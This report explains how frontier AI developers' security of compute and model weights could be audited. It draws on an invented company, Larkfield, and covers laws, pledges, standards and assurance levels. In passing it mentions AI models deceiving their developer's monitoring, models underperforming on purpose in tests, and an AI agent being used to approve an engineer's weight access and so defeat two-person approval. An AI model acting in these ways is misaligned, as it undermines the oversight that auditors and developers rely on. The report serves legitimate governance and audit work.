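# Auditing how frontier AI developers govern their computing power and model weights

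## What a governance audit of an AI developer examines

A governance audit of an AI developer is an independent examination of how the company makes, carries out and checks its decisions about safety and security. The auditor compares what the company does with stated criteria, which may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. This report covers frontier developers, the companies that train AI models that are among the most capable in existence.

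AI developers' safety claims are hard to check from outside. A developer may announce that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, or that spies could not steal its model weights, but the evidence for either claim is in confidential records. Some of those records should stay confidential, because publishing a full account of a company's defences would help an attacker. An auditor reads the records privately, then publishes a conclusion that customers, insurers and governments can use.

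*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with 48 authors, is the fullest proposal for such audits. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit institute AVERI to press for independent audits, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably do more business if audits became normal. The paper is therefore advocacy as well as analysis, though its account of what outside assessors get to see draws on people who have done such assessments. The matter is now pressing because six large companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

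Larkfield, a company invented for this example, sells a chat assistant and a programming agent, and rents its computers from two cloud providers. It has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, Larkfield promises not to sell any model until a safety committee has reviewed tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It also promises that no employee acting alone can copy the weights of its best model out of the company.

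### Weights and compute

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, stored in one or more files. Running the model means using those numbers to calculate a reply to a user's text.

The weights matter so much because they hold the result of everything spent on producing them, and a thief avoids that expense. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only the hardware to run the model, at a cost then below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Larkfield's filters, account bans and monitoring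 all run on Larkfield's computers, so they would not affect a copy running elsewhere, and Larkfield could not get the copy back. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Compute means both the computing hardware a developer can use and the amount of calculation done on it, which engineers count in individual arithmetic operations, or FLOP. It limits what a company can train and how many copies of a model it can run at once. Because developers use different chips, researchers convert them to a common unit, the equivalent of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes the conversion as dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. A million of Google's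 TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

Frontier AI developers have very large fleets of chips, and outsiders know their size only roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and gave a 90 percent interval of about 1.0 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. If "dozens" means at least two dozen, each run would use around 4 percent of that fleet or less, so anyone who looks only at announced products could miss it.

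Announced products are a poor guide to how a developer used its chips. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI point out that the final training run comes at the end of a long exploration. The company first runs experiments at various sizes, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases, so Larkfield may train thirty models in a year and announce only one.

Compute is easier for an auditor to account for than model weights. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that hardware is a physical good which people can identify, count and track, whereas anyone can share data, algorithms and trained models without giving them up. A missing chip leaves an empty slot in a rack, but someone can steal weights by copying them, which leaves the original in place. For weights, an auditor therefore has to establish who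 could have made a copy and whether anyone would have noticed.

Even so, weights are easier to guard than know-how. A company can keep weights in a file on a few secured servers, whereas techniques are spread across code, chat messages and researchers' heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). The same work reports that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An auditor can use a tally of Larkfield's compute to estimate the limit on what it could have built, but that limit rises each year even if the company buys no more chips.

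### Audits, tests and certificates

Brundage and colleagues use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it, and *verification* for checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit may include both. It is an audit because a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give other people grounds for confidence.

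Suppose outside biologists spend two weeks questioning Larkfield's new model and get no useful help with a pathogen. This is a model evaluation. It provides evidence about the first promise, but it cannot show whether the safety committee saw the result before launch, or whether Larkfield is selling the version the biologists tested.

A penetration test provides evidence about the second promise. Larkfield hires skilled attackers, agrees on rules with them, and lets them try to reach the weights. If they succeed, the company has found a weakness to fix. A failed attempt is less informative, because a hostile state may succeed where a hired team imitating one did not.

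Certification ends with a formal statement that a company or product meets a fixed standard. If Larkfield held a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, that would be evidence of ordinary good practice. But Brundage and colleagues found that outside examination of AI-specific security issues, including the protection of model weights, was far less developed than conventional security auditing. The standard also does not cover whether a committee reviewed a biology test.

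A governance audit most closely resembles a financial audit, in which accountants also read confidential records, test the company's safeguards against error and publish an opinion. At Larkfield, financial auditors would see the cloud providers' invoices and check that the accounts record them properly, but they would have little reason to ask which models the rented chips trained. A governance auditor would ask that, and would also want the biologists' report, the attackers' report, the certificate, the committee's minutes and the launch date.

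### Three things to join up

Brundage and colleagues say a lead auditor has to bring together models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Models and systems include both the model and the software around it, such as filters and user logins. For hardware, the auditor examines how much the company has, how well the company guards it and how it is divided among projects. Governance covers how the company decides on training and release, how it responds to incidents, how clear its lines of responsibility are, and its safety culture, meaning roughly whether people cut corners and whether anyone objects when they do.

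An auditor who examines only part of a company can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole, even if the findings about that part are correct. The paper calls this an abstraction error, and an auditor could make it at Larkfield in several ways. The public assistant might behave well while an unfiltered research version works inside the company with access to all its code. Or the auditor might approve the assistant two weeks before an engineer connects it to a new tool, which changes the risk without changing the weights. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help a user who splits the task into harmless-looking pieces. A company can also have poor security for its weight storage even if its public service is well protected. According to the paper, at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

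Auditors can use each kind of evidence to correct the others. If Larkfield's chips ran at full load in March but the models on its list account for only half of that work, the auditor has a reason to ask about the research version. The gap might come from sloppy bookkeeping or from concealment. To judge which, the auditor needs to know who compiled the records and what that person stood to gain. Auditors therefore use what they learn about governance to decide how far to trust the other evidence.

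Brundage and colleagues accept that such breadth is hard to achieve, and they allow an audit to cover only part of a company. They ask that the audit's conclusions state what the auditor had to assume in treating that part as representative.

### The auditor's vocabulary

Larkfield's second promise, that no employee acting alone can copy out the weights, is an example of a *criterion*, the standard an audit measures against. To keep the promise, the company has set up an *internal control*, meaning a rule, approval, check or technical barrier that should prevent or detect a failure. Here, software requires a second person's approval before anyone opens the storage. The *evidence* might consist of access logs, a list of administrator accounts, interviews, and a trial in which the auditor watches one engineer try to get in alone. If three engineers turn out to have kept old accounts that bypass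 the second approval, the auditor writes a *finding* that states what the criterion required, what the evidence showed, and why the difference matters.

*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that the finished audit supports. Auditors in other industries distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. With limited assurance, Larkfield's auditor might report that a few weeks' review, based heavily on the company's own statements, found nothing that contradicted the promise. Reasonable assurance requires more direct evidence and supports a positive statement, such as that the control existed and worked throughout the period. Brundage and colleagues place reasonable assurance at the second of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels.

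Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty. *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, a chapter from the 2007 edition of the US government's auditing standards, defines audit risk as the possibility that an auditor's conclusions are improper or incomplete. The causes it lists include weak evidence, a poor audit process, and deliberate omission or fraud by the organization being audited. Fraud is the hardest of these to deal with. Financial audits have a weak record of catching it, yet the public tends to believe they guarantee its absence.

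Later editions have replaced the 2007 text. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) is the current version for auditors of American government programmes, and ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) offers international guidance on running an audit and judging an auditor's competence. These documents help auditors conduct an audit, but the criteria for assessing an AI developer have to come from elsewhere. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no set of criteria for frontier AI that was both widely accepted and detailed enough.

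### Practice at the end of 2025

Their survey of existing work concluded that frontier AI auditing, as they defined it, did not yet exist. Most outside assessors had the same access as any customer, so they sent questions to a model and studied the answers. A few got access before release, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for days. Assessors mostly measured what models could do in biology, chemistry, nuclear matters and hacking, and increasingly whether models tended to deceive. They typically could not see governance structures or systems in internal use, and the survey found no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

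The specialised organisations were also thinly staffed, employing perhaps a few hundred people on frontier AI between them. Another obstacle was that developers' public claims were often too vague to verify.

In one exception, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their lowest assurance level, though they add that work at that level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could therefore say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. The survey may understate how deep some assessments went, because the contracts behind such work are usually confidential and Brundage and colleagues relied on their own experience where nothing was in print.

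Access has since improved at at least one company. In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR, who may do much more than query a finished model. They may see source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four assignments ITPro describes cover models, their training and their monitoring, but not the company's ownership, board or custody of the weights.

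### The order of the work

An audit of the whole company would go through the following steps. In practice they overlap, and an auditor who finds something unexpected late in the audit should be free to widen its scope.

1. Choose the criteria: the laws that bind the company, the standards that apply to it and the promises it has made.
2. Settle the scope, the access the auditor will have and the level of assurance to aim for.
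3. Appoint an independent auditor, under a contract in which payment does not depend on the result.
4. Establish who controls the company, including anyone who could overrule its safety committee.
5. Test whether the internal controls work and whether the board acts on what it learns.
6. Account for compute by matching all the work the hardware could have done against the work the company has declared.
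7. Check that account against physical inspection and signed records from the machines.
8. Trace every copy of the weights, from creation to deletion.
9. Test whether someone could copy the weights out without setting off an alarm.
10. Report the findings, after giving the company a chance to correct errors of fact but not to negotiate the conclusion.
11. Return to see whether the company has fixed what the auditor found, and withdraw any conclusion that later changes have made untrue.

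## The laws, pledges and standards an auditor measures against

Without criteria, an audit gives only the auditor's opinion. Suppose two auditors learn that nine Larkfield engineers can open the storage that holds its best model's weights. One thinks nine is too many, while the other has seen worse elsewhere and is content. Neither can show that the other is wrong until they agree on a rule. Readers also need to know the rule, because "Larkfield complied" means little without it.

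The criteria differ in how exact they are and in what happens to a company that fails to meet them. The newest is a pledge with no legal force. Only one American law requires an audit, and that requirement starts in 2028.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main wording. Each company commits to four layers of control:

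1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
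4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

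The auditor is therefore in place up to a month before the standards are. A firm that signs a contract in December may have to begin work without criteria or help write the ones it will later apply, which weakens its independence. The auditor's task is also unclear. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, but the December statement, as CNA quotes it, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". A firm that monitors a company's models every day is operating one of the controls, so it cannot also assess that control as an outsider.

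The accord creates no regulatory requirement, Infosecurity Magazine reported, though Trump called it morally binding. National Law Review notes that it also sets no rules for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require their findings to be published. Its four commitments don't mention model weights or compute, so an auditor could do everything the accord calls for without asking who can copy the weights.

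### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended after passage, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws focus on disclosure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a frontier AI framework. RAISE requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

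SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and what internal governance it uses to make sure staff follow the framework. The statute does not set a specific level of security. It uses compute to define which companies it covers, but does not require developers to report how they divide their chips among projects.

Under SB 53, however, a large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A signatory that copies the accord's four layers into its framework therefore turns a moral commitment into a legal one. An auditor should check where a company made each promise, because a promise in the framework carries more legal weight than the same promise in a blog post, although California also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

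### The Illinois audit

Illinois added an audit requirement in July 2026. Its law is otherwise very similar to the other two, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, a developer with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. This duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large if that is later. The developer's duty to publish a framework under the Illinois law starts on the same day, so the first auditors will have little history to examine unless the company already keeps a framework for California.

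Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever materials are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. The company may forbid copying or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the internal controls in detail. This assessment must cover whether the company has given the responsible senior staff real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish it with a high-level summary. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It sends the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency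 and attorney general. They may request access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy.

The audit covers one section of the Act, which contains the rules on frameworks, reports about new models, risks from internal use and false statements. The duty to report incidents and the protections for whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would examine them only indirectly, for example because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

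The rules on weights have two gaps. First, the framework must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, and a company might argue that a model on public sale has been released even though its weights are still secret. Second, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, as in California's law. If a spy copied Larkfield's best model and had not yet hurt anyone with it, Larkfield would have no duty under the Act to report the theft.

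Compute appears only in the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the auditor still has a reason to ask for compute records. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training and 2 × 10²⁵ afterwards exceeds the threshold, but a company that counted only the original run would leave the model out of its framework.

A company that skips the audit or breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is 0.6 percent of the minimum revenue that triggers the audit requirement. For the largest developers, bad publicity from a published report is probably a greater threat than the penalty.

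### The European code

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more specific about weights. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, and those that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. In August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

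Signatories set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker they intend to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They then adopt the security measures in the code's appendix, which read almost like an auditor's checklist:

- The company keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- Its systems raise an alert if someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage.
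- It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and uses hardware that shields them while a model runs.
- It limits physical access to data centres and searches them for intruders and planted devices.
- It screens staff who could reach the weights, and has outsiders review its security.

A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective. It must also submit an initial report of any serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days, whether or not anyone was harmed.

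Commitment 8, on governance, requires the company to make specific people or bodies responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risk, and for providing assurance that the process works. It also requires the company to give them enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor can check the computing power by comparing how much the safety team requested with how much it received. The commitment also calls for a healthy risk culture, in which leaders communicate the framework clearly and staff can challenge decisions without retaliation.

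The code relies on outsiders to evaluate models and review security, but it does not require one auditor to examine the whole company and publish an opinion.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), that would go further than any of the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would impose two separate duties to bring in outsiders.

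An annual compliance audit would apply to any frontier developer that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The audit's rules on independence, access and publication follow the Illinois law closely. The auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, but the framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

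Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the framework, governance and safeguards were good enough. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so that the company could not negotiate the text before officials saw it.

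The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and estimates that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is three in a hundred, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. Nobody knows how to measure the probability that precisely, so two honest assessors could disagree.

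The triggers for reporting incidents are much easier to apply. A company would have to report anyone accessing, modifying or exfiltrating a frontier model's weights without authorisation, even if no one came to harm. It would also have to report loss of control of a model, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert the company's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The company would have 72 hours to report after it had reasonable grounds to believe that an incident had occurred. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day a violation continued would count as a separate violation.

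Much of the dispute concerns section 9, which would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. States could still protect minors, enforce general laws and regulate how people and businesses use AI.

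At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for one consistent national standard because conflicting state rules burden companies, especially smaller ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia complained that a three-year override of state laws would be "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The override in the July bill has no expiry date, so his objection applies more strongly to it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them.

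Trahan has since moved towards Butler's position. On 19 November she published an outline under which the federal rules would be a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The outline would also let officials order a company to correct inadequate safeguards. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal rules.

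Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it with Democrats in control of both chambers. For now, an auditor can use the bill's definitions but cannot hold a company to them.

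### Standards from other fields

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issues ISAE 3000, the accounting profession's standard for examining almost anything other than past financial statements. It contains nothing specific to AI, but it sets out how to plan the work, gather evidence and word a conclusion, and when to refuse the job.

Under ISAE 3000, the criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would measure the matter in reasonably consistent ways. If the criteria are unsuitable, the practitioner should not accept the engagement unless a law requires it. A firm that followed the standard would therefore have to agree with a company on what "safe" meant before taking a contract to confirm that the company's models are safe.

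ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls, including one on documenting computing resources, and the company explains which it has adopted and which it has left out. An outside body can certify the management system. The certificate would show that Larkfield has an orderly way of deciding how to protect its weights, but the protections it chose might still be too weak to stop a determined thief.

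The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers auditors more practical guidance. Its AI Controls Matrix lists controls for AI services, and the accompanying guidelines suggest how to audit them. One version is for model providers, the companies that build and train models. Because the matrix serves suppliers of every size, the auditor still has to decide how strong a control must be at a company that foreign intelligence services want to steal from. RAND's security levels, which rank defences by the strongest attacker they would probably stop, can help with that decision.

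| Source of criteria | Force in December 2026 | Audit | Weights | Compute | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Pledge without penalties | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for a report | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Internal team and board committee |
| California SB 53 | Law in force | None | Framework describes security of unreleased weights | Coverage threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Framework describes internal governance |
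| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | None | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California, with a state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 1 January 2028 | Annual, with a redacted report published | Similar to California; theft reportable only after death or injury | Coverage threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Auditor assesses internal controls |
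| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law | Outside evaluations and security reviews | Detailed measures; theft reportable within five days | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; resources for risk staff | Commitment 8 assigns responsibilities |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Annual audit; IVO report every six months for the largest companies | Any unauthorised access reportable within 72 hours | Coverage threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Federal minimum for frameworks; IVO judges adequacy |
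| ISAE 3000 | Binds practitioners who adopt it | Method for the whole engagement | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Internal audits and outside certification | No set level of protection | Documentation of computing resources | Full management system |
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Voluntary | Suggested checks for each control | Controls for model security | Controls for infrastructure | Controls for governance and risk |

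None of these sources requires a company to account for all the computing it has done. An auditor who wants to match Larkfield's chips against its declared projects must write that requirement into the contract.

### Turning a promise into a test

Suppose Larkfield's website states, "We protect our weights." No evidence could prove this false, because even after a theft the company could reply that it had protected the weights but the thief was highly skilled.

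The auditor begins by asking which weights the sentence covers. Larkfield may be thinking of the finished model on its main servers, but a thief would be equally happy with a backup, a compressed version or a copy saved near the end of training. The next question is whom the company means to stop. Larkfield's framework already promises that no employee acting alone can copy out the weights of its best model, so the auditor starts with the lone insider and leaves foreign intelligence services for a separate criterion. The two sides then agree on a period, on the records that will serve as evidence and on what counts as failure. They might arrive at this:

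> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, nobody could read or copy the unencrypted weights of Larkfield's best model, in any version or location, unless a second authorised person had approved that particular access beforehand. A single unapproved access counts as a failure. Larkfield logged every access in a system that people with access to the weights could not alter.

Each phrase requires a check by the auditor. "Any version or location" requires a complete list of copies, so the auditor compares Larkfield's register with its cloud bills and a scan of its storage. "Could" covers what was possible as well as what happened, so the auditor has an engineer, acting alone, try to open the weights. "Every access" means the auditor cannot rely on a small sample of the log.

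If the log lists 412 accesses and three had no approval, an auditor who checks 60 entries at random will miss all three about 62 percent of the time. Sampling suits a criterion that tolerates a few errors, such as late paperwork. But a thief needs only one access, so the auditor should match all 412 entries against the approvals, which software can do quickly.

The new criterion covers less than the original promise. It would not catch two engineers working together or an outsider who had taken over two accounts. If Larkfield passes, the auditor can report that the two-person rule worked for six months, but not that the weights are protected.

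### Who should write the criteria

In California, New York and Illinois, the company writes most of the rules it must follow. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend California's version of this design in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims.

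A company can write promises it is sure to keep. Suppose Larkfield promises two-person approval for every access to its weights, and a rival promises only "appropriate safeguards". An engineer at each company then copies some weights without a second person's approval. Larkfield has clearly broken its framework and may have to pay, while the rival can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. A law that punishes broken promises therefore gives every company a reason to make its next framework vaguer. Because companies are audited against different promises, two with clean reports may also have very different levels of safety.

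A company can also change its promises. Illinois requires it to publish a material change within 30 days and give a justification, but nobody has to approve the change. If Larkfield expects to fail its two-person rule in April, it can drop the rule in March and comply with its framework all year. An auditor can at least expose this by testing each month's conduct against the version in force at the time and listing every promise the company weakened.

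Defenders of flexible criteria reply that fixed rules go out of date. National Law Review argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age considerably better than a rule on how to construct a model. The compute thresholds support this argument. If better algorithms still halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, as they did up to 2023, then after two years a developer can match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the compute, about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The new model would fall outside the American laws despite being just as capable. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold to exempt models no longer at the frontier, but not lower it to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

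Officials may also be unable to write good rules yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on audit and risk evaluation methods that do not yet exist. If a regulator wrote today's tests into law, auditors might have to keep running them even after the tests stopped measuring anything useful.

The reply is much stronger for tests of what a model can do than for custody of its weights. Tests of biological or hacking ability need frequent replacement as models improve. But a company will need to know where copies of its weights are and who can open them, no matter what it trains next, so there is little reason to let each company decide whether to keep a register.

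The European code offers a workable compromise because it sets an objective and a default measure but accepts other measures that achieve the same result. Larkfield's auditor can take a similar approach without a new law, by testing the company against its own framework, then against the code's security measures, and reporting the two results separately. Readers might then learn that Larkfield kept all its promises but had no complete list of where its weights were stored.

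## Setting the scope, access and level of assurance

Larkfield and its auditor have agreed on a test for the two-person rule. They still have to decide which systems the auditor will examine (scope), what material the auditor will see (access) and how confident the auditor should be in the conclusion (level of assurance). These choices depend on each other. An auditor who gets three weeks and no storage logs cannot be confident about who opened the weights.

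The White House accord leaves the choices open, and assessors have no settled practice to follow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the scope and protocols of outside assessments, or on how companies should act on the results. Each signatory will therefore negotiate its own terms, and has an interest in steering the auditor towards the areas where it performs best.

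### Four scoping errors

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. Developers keep many versions of a model at once, including research models, previews for partners and custom weights transferred to a customer's data centre. Suppose Larkfield has sent a custom version to a bank. The auditor tests the main model's store and finds that the two-person rule works, but at the bank a single administrator can open the files. The auditor should therefore get a list of every version before choosing a sample, and should choose it without Larkfield's help.

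*Configuration drift* happens when the settings around a model change after the audit. Larkfield's weight store passes its audit in March. In April, to speed up launches, an engineer gives the deployment software standing permission to read the weights without approval. The weights and the written policy haven't changed, but the auditor's conclusion no longer holds. An auditor can't prevent this, but can list the settings the conclusion depends on and have software report any change to them.

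Systems that are safe on their own can also be unsafe when combined. Larkfield's storage correctly requires approval from two accounts, and its login system correctly lets engineers create accounts for AI agents. Together, they let one engineer request the weights and have an agent approve the request. Testing each system separately would not reveal this problem.

Methods for catching this kind of error are immature. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published approaches to auditing how AI components work together. More than half of the documents did not identify the auditor, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. The review concluded that the work resembled evaluation more than formal auditing.

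The last error is to infer from strong product security that internal security is strong too. Larkfield's public service may check every login and limit how fast anyone can query the model. But if 300 researchers can read the half-trained copies on a research cluster, a thief could target that cluster instead of the public service.

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company as a remedy, but this breadth makes tests of behaviour less precise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of Brundage's co-authors, warned that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation to the result. An audit of weight custody is easier to widen, because more weight stores take more time to check but each one is no harder to check than the last.

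### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues describe the cost estimates for their four AI Assurance Levels as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; organisation chart; written statements by the company | $300,000 to $600,000 | Achievable already |
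| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals of key systems; unredacted safety documents; samples of logs; compute records; interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internals of all models; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

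At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to get round the safeguards, reads what the company supplies and interviews key staff. This can expose abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards and obvious gaps between policies and documents. But the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, so would miss an undisclosed training run, deliberate concealment or a policy that staff ignore. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At Larkfield, the auditor could confirm that a two-person policy existed and that the head of security described it consistently.

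AAL-2 rests mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and uses statistical signatures to check that customers get the same model. The auditor also traces release decisions through checklists and minutes. These checks can reveal carelessness, selective reporting of good results and gaps between policy and practice. In the paper's example, the auditor reproduces the company's capability tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure for one launch. At this level, Larkfield's auditor could match all 412 logged accesses against approvals, but would have to assume that nobody had tampered with the log. The auditor would probably miss sophisticated fraud and problems in systems outside the sample.

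At AAL-3, everything is in scope unless the parties exclude it. The auditor watches training runs and launches as they happen and can examine any area of concern. With adequate compute accounting, the auditor could report that the company had conducted no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The auditor would detect most concealment, but a company might still hide something by compromising the monitoring equipment or conspiring with its suppliers.

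An AAL-4 audit has to hold up against a company with the will and ample resources to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect data centres at short notice, take apart sample chips and attack their own verification tools. They also offer rewards to staff who report theft or unaccounted compute. The teams should be able to detect even fairly small hidden training runs. They might conclude from signed hardware records, for example, that the company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat the auditors.

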